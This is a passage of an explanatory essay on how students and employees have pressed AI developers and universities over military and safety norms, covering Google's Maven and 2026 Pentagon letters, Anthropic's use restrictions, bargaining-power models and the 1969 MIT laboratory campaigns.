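# Student and employee activism and the safety norms of AI developers

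## What student and employee activists ask of AI developers

Since the 1960s, students and employees have tried to stop or limit research they consider dangerous, at first mostly in campus weapons laboratories and later inside technology companies. Much of that effort now concerns artificial intelligence, especially frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Activists sign petitions, turn down recruiters, strike and resign to change a developer's safety norms, meaning the rules and settled expectations about what the company will not build, sell or release, or what it must test and disclose first.

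Activists' best-known victory and one of their clearest defeats both came at Google. In April 2018 some 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). In 2026 close to 600 employees signed a letter against a new Pentagon deal, which lets the military use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". This time management refused to back down, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The letter went to the chief executive on 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (Bloomberg, 2026).

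Current and former employees told Nolan that staff have lost the leverage they once had. They may well be right, but the two letters also asked for different things. The 2018 petition opposed one contract for one purpose, while the 2026 letter opposed every classified use of a general-purpose model. The 2018 victory also looks smaller now, because the pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which Google published after the Maven dispute, disappeared from its website in February 2025.

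### The people involved

Belfield, who surveyed this activism from 2013 to 2019, counts graduate students and faculty in the "AI community" alongside company researchers, engineers and campaigners. These groups have different kinds of leverage. Students have no employer to bargain with, but they can decline to join one, or press the university that trains them and may house the contested research. Rank-and-file staff have numbers and usually know things that outsiders do not, although a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the 2026 contract because Google never clearly announced it to them. Competition for star researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Managers face a different problem when one of these researchers threatens to leave than when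 another employee signs a petition.

Management makes the decision, but managers do not all agree. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the 2026 Google letter, The Next Web reported. The customer is the government, above all the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It wants "any lawful use" clauses, which let a government customer use a model for any legal purpose. The government also regulates the industry, so employees who oppose it as a buyer in February may petition it as a regulator in July.

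Belfield suggests that in 2018 managers and the Pentagon seem to have thought they were the only two parties involved, and had not prepared for employees to withhold their agreement. Belfield treats those employees as having something like a veto, but the events of April 2026 suggest that it was never secure.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two basic options in 1970: voice, which means trying to change an organisation from inside, and exit, which means leaving it. Employees used both in the same dispute in early 2026. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse certain military uses, while Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over that company's Pentagon deal, as Fortune (2026) reported. Kalinowski also gave reasons in public, which makes the resignation an act of voice as well. Many departures are quieter,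 partly because technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which restrict what people can say even after they leave.

### Limits on use and limits on development

Student and employee activists ask for two kinds of limits, one on who may use a model and for what, and the other on how a company develops its models, whoever the customer is.

A use restriction limits what a customer may do with a model. Employees were asking for similar limits well before the current models existed. In 2018, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce published open letters during the dispute over technology companies' work for US immigration and border agencies. In 2020, more than 1,600 Google employees asked the company to stop selling technology to the police, according to Fortune (2020). The February 2026 letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", named domestic mass surveillance and killing without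 human oversight as uses to restrict. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes the letter.

Those were already Anthropic's two restrictions, and the company's reasons for them show why the word "lawful" matters. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed out that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A capable model could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life, so an "any lawful use" clause would permit much of what the surveillance restriction forbids. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's AI systems are too unreliable to run them. That objection weakens as the models improve,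 so employees who oppose autonomous killing on principle may find in a few years that their chief executive no longer agrees with them.

The April letter at Google went further and asked the company to reject all classified work. Its signers reasoned that Google's employees cannot see what the model is doing on a classified network, so harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Quartz (2026) reported that they also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a standing ethics board that includes employees. Neither of these two requests would require Google to prohibit any use of its models.

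Activists' demands about development concern testing before release, disclosure of the results, the freedom of staff to warn others, and the pace of development. The most studied example of a company's own rules on these matters is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first version, published in September 2023, defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the 2026 replacement, which includes a risk report every three to six months, a public list of non-binding safety goals, and fewer firm commitments. Staff can report suspected violations through an anonymous channel, and those with regular clearance receive the risk reports without redactions.

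The main document on the pace of AI development is Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This request is more modest than headlines about "brakes" suggest, because the signers asked for the means to slow down and the statement did not require any employer to do so.

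Winning a demand about how AI is used does not necessarily help activists win one about how it is developed, as two decisions by Anthropic in one week show. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without the commitment to pause. On 26 February, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand to drop the two use restrictions, despite a threat to remove the company from military systems. Duffy and Eadicicco of CNN reported that the decisions were unrelated. If so, the example is more instructive, because the same leaders held firm on one kind of norm and loosened another under separate pressures.

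The pressure on the pause commitment came from competitors. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that a company that stops alone falls behind, loses its ability to do safety research and leaves the lead to less careful rivals. A pause at one developer gives the world little extra time if the others carry on. Use restrictions depend less on what others do. If Anthropic does not let Claude select targets, Claude does not select targets, whatever OpenAI or xAI has signed. Another company's model may do it instead, which is a serious objection to refusal, but the employees have at least obtained what they asked of their own employer.

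One can overstate what Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund note that the existing safeguards stayed in place, that the old policy contained an escape clause, and that they had never thought a pause likely. They also argue that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, a developer that believes only collective action will work ought to push harder for regulation.

The two kinds of demand also go to different recipients. Google could have turned down a contract as soon as it received the letter. No employer could grant what the pacing statement asks for, so it is addressed to the US government, which is probably also why executives found it easy to sign. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against the idea the same day, and some critics suspected companies of trying to rewrite the rules through regulation after falling behind,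 according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

### Five degrees of success

A five-step scale, ordered roughly by how hard each kind of change is to undo, helps check activists' claims of victory and companies' claims to have listened.

1. A statement. The company or its leaders endorse the demand in public. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic did this for the pacing statement, as Huxiu reported. It cost them little and committed them to no particular act.
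2. A written policy. The company publishes a rule for itself, which it can also rewrite by itself. Google's 2018 principles and Anthropic's scaling policy both belong here.
3. A binding contract or law. Somebody outside the company's management can now enforce the limit, or the company can enforce it against a customer.
4. Changed practice. A project ends, a customer loses access, a test takes place that would not otherwise have taken place.
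5. Change that survives for years, through new leaders, new rivals and at least one good commercial reason to abandon it.

A commitment's step on the scale depends on how binding it is, whatever document it appears in. Google's 2026 contract includes a sentence stating that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). Experts told Nolan that the sentence imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It therefore counts as a statement on this scale, even though it appears in a contract. Google and OpenAI both say they have the same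 red lines, meaning limits they will not trade away, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported, but their contracts appear to differ.

Change does not always follow the steps in order, either. A company can change its practice by applying a rule it already had. Its practice can also change while its policy stays the same. Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract in December 2022, according to The Next Web's chronology, more than two years before it deleted the weapons pledge. This broke no promise, because cloud services are not weapons, but anyone tracking only the text of the principles would have missed where Google's business was going.

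### Why the cause is hard to establish

When a company makes a change after its staff demanded it, it may have acted because of them. It may also have been responding to customers, the press or a legal risk, or its leaders may already have believed in the change.

In August 2025 The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored some 8,000 terabytes of intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A formal review by Microsoft was public by 16 August, and on 25 September the company cut off part of the unit's access, according to Lawfare. Employees had by then protested for months over the company's ties to Israel, and at one point occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, as Calcalist reported. Microsoft (2025) said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, and that its terms of service prohibit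 mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The dates suggest that press coverage triggered the cut-off, which came less than two months after a detailed news report, when months of protest had not produced one. Yet the protests may have made the report harder to ignore, and a company whose president has just had his office occupied has good reason not to credit the occupiers. Timing is the easiest evidence to get and the easiest to misread, since one event in the news can stir up employees, journalists and customers together. It is the strongest evidence of staff influence when a company reverses itself soon after staff act and little else has happened in between. Otherwise, it is fairer to say that the reversal followed the activism than that the activism caused it.

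Internal documents, when they come to light, are much stronger evidence than a public explanation, although whoever leaks them also chooses which ones to leak. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that favours the AI industry and that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he told staff the matter had become "so much of a distraction", which could mean pressure from employees or bad publicity. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on a set of internal Slack messages. Accounts of OpenAI's wider turn towards accepting regulation still conflict. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring it about, while a spokesperson said that the progress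 of the company's own technology "ultimately drives our policy positions".

The remaining method is to compare similar companies under similar outside pressure. Engadget counted over 450 signatures on "We Will Not Be Divided", almost 400 of them from Google. Yet lawyers who spoke to Nolan judged Google's eventual contract more permissive than OpenAI's. Google has a far larger workforce, so its 400 signers may have had less influence than OpenAI's few dozen, and OpenAI has published only part of its contract. OpenAI had also faced a customer boycott of ChatGPT, after which its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The comparison cannot separate the influence of customers from that of staff, but it is evidence against a simple rule that more signatures bring tighter limits.

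## When staff can make an employer give way

A petition does a company no direct harm, but managers worry when it is a sign that staff who are hard to replace might leave, or that customers will hear of the dispute and side with the staff. Whether that worry outweighs the value of a contract depends on who signed, how well the company could do without them, and what the customer could do to the company if it refused the work.

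In 2020, when most discussion of the subject was still in the press, Belfield gave the first systematic account of when AI staff can make an employer give way. Following a 2010 study by Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, Belfield defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Absorbing losses matters as much as imposing them. An engineer who would hurt Google by leaving, but would also lose the right to live in the United States, has much less power than an equally skilled colleague with a US passport.

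### Belfield's forecasts after six years

Dau-Schmidt and Ellis name five factors that determine whether employers or employees have more bargaining power: the employer's products, the structure of bargaining, the technology of production, general economic conditions, and the employees' commitment to acting together. Belfield judged in 2020 that every factor except the structure of bargaining favoured AI staff, and expected most of these advantages to last.

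The forecast about products has held up fairly well. Belfield argued that software needs constant upkeep, so a company cannot stockpile it and wait out a dispute, and that a company selling to the public is more vulnerable to bad publicity than one like Palantir, which relies on large clients. OpenAI's promise to renegotiate after the ChatGPT boycott fits this. But Google also sells to the public, and it met less trouble when it signed a deal that lawyers consider looser. Selling to the public helps staff only when consumers notice, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google seemed to be hoping people had "moved on".

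Belfield expected employers to keep their structural advantage in bargaining, and they have. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers across 28 American workplaces and described the legal obstacles to organising (*The Future of Tech Labor*, 2025). A US union usually has to win a majority vote company by company, and H-1B visas tie many foreign engineers' immigration status to one employer. Britain may be an exception. In May 2026 DeepMind's UK staff launched a bid to form what would be the first union at a frontier developer (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026).

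Belfield was least sure about the labour market. Estimates of the world's AI talent pool then ranged from 22,400 people to 300,000, and Belfield expected the pool to grow, which would weaken staff's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. Instead, the market split. Belfield cited salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little experience as a sign of scarcity. The largest pay packages of 2025 were hundreds of times bigger, although a package usually covers several years. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that underlies modern language models, and lost Shazeer to OpenAI less than two years later, according to The Executive Brief's *John Jumper exits Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

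Ordinary engineers, by contrast, have lost bargaining power in the past few years. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that companies believe AI "may even be able to replace engineers". A current DeepMind researcher also said that automation was reducing headcounts and making internal pushback harder. Berliner Gazette's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?* connects this loss of bargaining power with how little protest there was when the large technology companies turned to the right politically.

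Belfield had foreseen a milder version of this, in which companies moved from research to routine implementation and needed less skilled people. Pacing the Frontier raises a more drastic possibility, stating that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. One signer, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, wrote that AI already performs "superhuman feats of software engineering". If so, staff who want limits on automated research have good reason to press for them soon, because their own leverage shrinks as that research succeeds. For a while, though, a small group may gain leverage, because someone who directs a thousand AI agents is harder to lose than someone who writes code alone.

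Commitment to collective action is the hardest factor to measure. Belfield cited a small 2019 survey of UK tech workers by the think tank Doteveryone, in which 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI professionals and found that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed, so they are weak evidence about the people who work at frontier developers now.

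Counts of what staff do are more recent, and their results are mixed. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched US newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers and found a peak in the late 2010s, with fewer actions and rarer successes since. Abdalla acknowledges that editors' choices may explain some of the decline, and the search ended in March 2025, before the large letters of 2026. Google's classified-work letter eventually drew around 1,000 signatures, about a third of the Maven total. The pacing statement drew more, but it was safer to sign.

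Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, give a reason to expect some of that commitment to outlast a lost campaign. Using their own data set of activism in the technology industry, they found that protest over pay and conditions was more likely at a company six months to a year after protest over social issues. They argue that professionals first organise because they want their work to benefit society, find allies and clash with management as they do so, and in some cases then turn to ordinary labour disputes. The result is a correlation, and bad management might well cause both kinds of protest. The DeepMind union bid fits the pattern only partly, because staff there turned to a union to contest military contracts.

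### Expertise and the supposed veto

Belfield also treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies. The scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a well-known example. A 2013 review by Cross lists five conditions under which such groups persuade: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them; respected data exist, and the experts' goals are compatible with those of existing institutions; the experts get involved early, or while the questions are still technical; and they are more credible and more united than their opponents.

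Belfield thought all of this broadly true of AI in 2020 but warned that the window might shrink as the terms of debate hardened and the subject became political. The warning proved accurate for military work. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to "any lawful use", and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such contracts would make it much harder to tighten the terms later. Belfield had also suspected that people who favoured working with the military might prove the more united side, and among company leaders they did, except at Anthropic. Data also remain scarce, because the work is classified.

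Staff still have access to leaders, but it has given them less influence than one might hope. In early 2026 Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, sent a 25-page proposal for contract limits directly to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that they never gave him an assessment. Conditions look better for staff who want to influence automated AI research, because that debate is still early and technical, its terms are unsettled, and the staff have allies among the developers' leaders. Belfield expected jumps in capability to keep raising new questions of this kind.

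Belfield's appendix applies the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players. A veto player is anyone whose agreement a change requires. Change is easier to block when there are many veto players, when they want different things, and when each is united internally. Belfield counted the US government, company management and employees as the three veto players in military AI. The most prominent American developers mostly did no research on autonomous weapons. The government and some managers wanted that to change, but a large group of employees did not agree.

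The analogy is limited because a second chamber of parliament has a constitutional right to stop a bill, however badly the first chamber wants it, while employees have no such right to stop a contract. They can stop one only if their refusal costs the company more than the contract is worth, so the outcome still depends on bargaining power. A veto also protects only what already exists. It helps staff who want their employer to stay out of something, but staff who want a new testing rule have to persuade management, which can veto the change.

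### An illustrative decision rule

Some simple arithmetic makes the bargaining argument easier to check. The rule below is an illustration with invented probabilities, and no company is known to use it. A company gives way to its staff when

Σ (p × c) + R > V + G

p is the chance that a person leaves because management rejects the demand, and c is the cost of replacing that person. The company adds up p × c for everyone involved. R is the reputation the company would lose by going ahead, V is the value of the contested work, and G is the penalty for refusing the work. Someone who was going to leave anyway adds nothing to the left-hand side.

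This example assumes a contract worth up to $200 million, the figure Common Dreams, citing Reuters, reported for Google's classified deal. For simplicity, it also assumes no loss of reputation.

| Who might leave | Expected cost of losing staff | Cost of refusing the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers, each with a 5% chance of leaving and a replacement cost of $1 million | $5 million | $200 million | The company signs |
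| 10 stars, each with a 20% chance of leaving and a replacement cost of $200 million | $400 million | $200 million | The company gives way |
| The same 10 stars, with a $2 billion government penalty for refusing | $400 million | $2.2 billion | The company signs |

At these prices, the company would have to lose 4,000 engineers to match the value of the contract, but a 10% chance of losing each of ten stars would be enough. Once the penalty is included, the company would lose $2.2 billion by refusing to sign, compared with $2 billion if it signed and all ten stars left.

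Governments do not always carry out their threats, so a company should count the penalty at its expected value. With the ten stars at 20%, the company gives way to its staff only if it puts the chance of a $2 billion penalty below 10%, so a government's threat does not need to be very convincing. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had already gone beyond threats. After Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, as Nolan reported. Google could then argue that refusing the same language carried serious legal and business risks.

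Anthropic refused anyway, so the rule must be incomplete. It has no term for what executives believe, and Anthropic's leaders held the two restrictions as their own position. They may also have expected to lose more of their staff by yielding than Google's leaders expected to lose, which the rule already covers with a larger p.

The rule is also too static. Abdalla found that companies have started to accept contract clauses that prevent cancellation under staff pressure. Such a clause makes it harder for a company to give way after it signs, so staff have the best chance beforehand, when they often do not know about the deal. Staff can also affect the buyer. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after a staff protest in 2018. Support among Google's researchers for Anthropic's lawsuits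 added to their doubts. Google signed the following month, so the reluctance did not last.

The $200 million replacement cost is the least certain number in the example because it is based on pay, and what a company will pay to attract a researcher may be quite different from what it loses when one leaves. Share prices offer another estimate. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running DeepMind, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several other senior researchers to start a company. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell around 5% on the news. For a company of Alphabet's size that is tens of billions of dollars at least, far more than any contract in the table. This probably overstates what the people were worth. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google's next model was months behind schedule at the time, and investors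 may have read the departures as a sign of deeper trouble.

### Why people who agree stay silent

The rule treats each person's chance of leaving as fixed, but that chance depends on what colleagues do. An engineer who resigns alone loses a salary and probably changes nothing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such situations in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

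Suppose ten researchers oppose a contract and are deciding whether to sign a letter under their own names. One will sign alone. One will sign after seeing one other name. Two need to see two names, two need three, one needs four, two need five, and the most cautious needs six. The first researcher signs, which brings in the second. Two names are enough for the next two, which makes four. Four names are enough for the three people who needed three or four, which makes seven, and seven are enough for the last three, so all ten sign.

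Suppose the company had laid off the researcher who needed to see just one other name before signing. The first researcher still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two names. The letter ends with one signature, even though the other eight hold the same views as in the first case.

A short list of names is therefore weak evidence that few people agree, and an employer can stop a letter by removing one early signer or making signers harder to see. After Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and a former employee told Nolan that this had made organising harder. Fear of retaliation also raises people's thresholds for signing. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), an interview study of 29 tech workers involved in collective action, lists employer retaliation among the risks that organisers most commonly experienced.

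*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on a related idea, Marwell and Oliver's theory that collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to begin. Reis proposes working with AI researchers to design tools that help them reflect on the political effects of their work, which might help reach that number. The tools could persuade undecided researchers, but they do little for someone who already agrees and does not want to be among the first to sign.

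Organisers can address that fear by letting people sign anonymously. They check that each signer works at the company and publish the total, but withhold the name of anyone who asks. The February 2026 letter "We Will Not Be Divided" worked like this. It was meant to counter the Pentagon's separate negotiations with each company, an approach that the signers wrote "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). When Axios reported on the letter, just over 160 Google employees had signed. Engadget later counted almost 400, and about half of all signers at the two companies had chosen to stay anonymous. That growth looks like a cascade, although it would look much the same if people had signed when they heard about the letter. At Amazon, over 1,000 unnamed employees signed a letter in November 2025 criticising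 the company's approach to AI, as Paoli reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (2025).

Anonymity weakens the signers' bargaining position. Management can see that 400 people object but not whether any of them is one of the ten it cannot do without, and an unnamed person cannot credibly threaten to resign. Signers also need to trust the organisers, who hold a list of names that the employer would like to have.

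A conditional pledge is a promise that takes effect only when a set number of people have made it. Suppose each of the nine researchers who remain after the layoff promises to sign if at least seven people make the same promise. Anyone who signs will then be joined by at least six colleagues, which is enough for even the most cautious. All nine can make the promise safely, and the letter that stalled at one signature gets nine. Someone trustworthy has to hold the pledges until the threshold is reached. The method works better for signatures than for resignations, because a person who has promised to quit can still back out when the day comes.

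John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing Pacing the Frontier, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. The companies face the same problem over slowing down.

### A few stars or many signatures

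Turner reached the conclusion in the table by intuition. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people it could hardly replace, or perhaps only one, were ready to leave.

There is some evidence for this at OpenAI. An investor in the company told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, which at least suggests that people who wanted a different policy blame the researchers. But other sources told Curi that executives were adapting to a wider political backlash, so OpenAI might have changed its position even without pressure from researchers.

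Google offers the better test, because Turner spent several months there asking senior people to act. Nearly all declined. Dean went further than most, promising in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons and signing a court brief in support of Anthropic in March 2026. Several senior employees had indicated that they would back Dean in a confrontation with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which was in effect a pledge conditional on Dean acting. Turner does not believe that Dean ever threatened to leave, and Google signed the deal.

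Money alone is a poor explanation for the stars' reluctance. Stars do have the most money to lose, especially if they hold a lot of unvested equity, meaning shares that an employee receives only after staying for a set time. But Curi reports that elite researchers get favourable vesting schedules, which should reduce what they give up by leaving, and Turner points out that every technology company would want to hire Dean. An engineer with a mortgage and an employer-sponsored visa has far less money at stake but would suffer more from losing it. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason for the stars' reluctance. Selection probably matters too, since people inclined to fight a company's management seldom rise to run its research.

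Besides Shazeer, stars who have left include the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026. But stars rarely tell management in advance that a particular decision will determine whether they stay. Without that warning, a departure gives staff no bargaining power, because the company has no reason to think that turning down a contract would have prevented it. Shazeer, for example, went to OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon deal.

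Dean's exit in August shows how little pressure even a very prominent departure can put on an employer. Turner welcomed it as consistent with the 2018 promise but noted that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. According to Fortune, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves more room for decisions that are not purely financial. Pichai praised Dean in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* and announced that Google would be a founding investor in his new company and supply its cloud computing. Because Google keeps a stake in Dean's next work, it loses less than the full cost of replacing him.

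This suggests that 20% is too high for the stars in the table. At 2% each, their expected cost to the company falls from $400 million to $40 million, and the $200 million contract goes ahead even without a threat from the government. The ten stars' expected cost is still eight times that of the 100 engineers, so Turner was probably right about where the leverage was. Signatures may matter mainly because they raise that 2%. A chief scientist who objects with the open support of thousands of colleagues takes a smaller personal risk than one who objects alone, and can show the chief executive that others agree.

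## Campus campaigns against weapons laboratories

The students and professors who opposed campus weapons laboratories in the late 1960s had leverage over the university, which needed the cooperation of its students and faculty and claimed to support open research, a principle that secret contracts visibly broke. They could not threaten to quit the laboratories, as a star researcher can threaten to leave Google, because few of them worked there and most of the people who did wanted to continue.

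The campaigns at MIT and Stanford followed much the same course. Activists found out what the laboratories were doing, published it, and disrupted campus life until the university appointed a committee. The committee proposed a compromise, and the trustees went beyond it or chose something else. Both campaigns ended in separation, which hardly any of the activists had asked for. Each university handed over a large laboratory to an independent body that continued its military work.

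### MIT's research stoppage

MIT did most of its work for the Pentagon at two large laboratories. The engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s, and its staff designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine missiles. At the peak of Apollo it employed more than 2,000 people, half of them on NASA contracts, according to the laboratory's own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). Lincoln Laboratory, in Lexington, first worked on air defence. By 1969 it had developed a radar that could find Viet Cong fighters under jungle foliage, as Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon* reported.

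Unease about the laboratories predated the protests. MIT discussed loosening or cutting its ties with them in 1956 and again in 1963 but changed nothing either time, according to *In the Public Interest* (2002), an MIT faculty report on secrecy in research. The Vietnam War led more people to take up the question. In December 1968, 50 senior professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed the *1968 MIT Faculty Statement* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 1968), which protested the misuse of scientific knowledge.

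*Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) traces the idea of a research strike to a dinner conversation among physics graduate students. The students recruited eminent professors to attract publicity but soon fell out with them over an open letter to President Nixon's science adviser. The students kept the original group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), and the faculty formed the Union of Concerned Scientists. According to Inside Higher Ed, the two sides also quarrelled over whether to use the word "strike". The professors then persuaded MIT to endorse a day of reflection on science and society, and a reviewer in Bunk argues that the protest lost most of its force as a result.

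At MIT on 4 March 1969, talks often filled a 1,200-seat auditorium, while most laboratories worked as usual. Bridger reports that about 50,000 students at more than fifty universities expressed their discontent that day. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, researchers who opposed the protest announced a 16-hour "work-in". The protest failed as a work stoppage, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had around 300 members that month, outlasted the Vietnam War and still campaigns on nuclear weapons.

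SACC demanded that MIT stop taking any Defense Department research money, end military officer training, and convert both laboratories to civilian work. It campaigned mainly against the guidance system for Poseidon, a Navy missile that would carry several warheads, each with its own target. SACC argued that such missiles would speed up the arms race.

Students planned to march on the Instrumentation Laboratory on 15 April, but Draper met them outside and invited a group to lunch, and the march became an open-air debate. On 21 April SACC asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on weapons research. Johnson refused and appointed a review panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school.

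### The Pounds Panel and the November actions

The panel included laboratory staff, student activists and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who flew in every week from Oxford. It held 20 formal meetings, and MIT took on no new classified projects in the meantime. Bridger's account, which draws on the transcripts, shows that members struggled to turn moral unease into policy. One student wondered whether a more democratic university would settle the matter. Jonathan Kabat, a biology student and SACC member, replied in effect that it would not, since the student body might vote to build a gas chamber. David Hoag of the Instrumentation Laboratory compared work on nuclear weapons to putting out the rubbish, an unpleasant job that someone has to do.

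The geophysicist Frank Press opposed classified research on campus, but he raised a difficulty that still applies to anyone who wants experts to leave military work. The Senate was then close to rejecting a missile-defence system that the Pentagon wanted, and senators could challenge it partly because people at places like MIT understood the technology.

The panel's final report, in October 1969, assumed that MIT would keep both laboratories. It recommended more civilian projects, closer links with teaching, less secrecy, and a standing committee to review the laboratories' work. The executive committee of MIT's trustees went further that month and barred new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", though it still allowed research on technology with defence applications. Draper, who had called the panel's investigation an "inquisition", left his post as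 director. He told the New York Times, "I was fired", but the Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) reported that he had retired.

The most disruptive protests came after this decision. The November Action Coalition, a loose group of Boston radicals, announced a demonstration at the Instrumentation Laboratory, where staff put screens over the windows and kept timber ready to bar the doors. The coalition had little support on campus. MIT's faculty gave Johnson a standing ovation for promising to call in the civil authorities against violence, according to Time. In early November activists blocked the president's office and tried to close the laboratory. Police cleared the streets, and the laboratory was open again by 9:45 a.m.

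The trustees adopted their weapons rule in October, so the November blockade cannot have caused it, though the blockade may have made it harder for them to retreat from it. Judging by the order of events, the spring campaign, which had produced the panel, still deserves more of the credit.

Johnson declared the academic year a trial period to see whether the laboratories could operate under the rule. A committee under the chemist John Sheehan checked every research proposal, and people at the laboratories nicknamed it the "Morals Committee". It delayed the Instrumentation Laboratory's proposal to design guidance for the Navy's next missile, Trident I, work that the laboratory considered key to its future.

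On 20 May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln could comply with the rule but the Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT had by then renamed after Draper, could not. MIT would therefore keep Lincoln and give up Draper. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* quoted MIT's vice president for research, who explained that Lincoln's work was "not so close to the hardware". MIT judged the research by how close it came to a finished weapon, regardless of its purpose, so Lincoln could stay even though it had developed the jungle radar.

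MIT therefore accepted serious financial costs to give up a laboratory, under a rule that the protests had helped bring about. That is a large effect for a campaign whose research strike hardly interrupted research. But Morgan and colleagues point out that many student activists had opposed separation because they wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and change what it did.

### Draper and Lincoln after the decision

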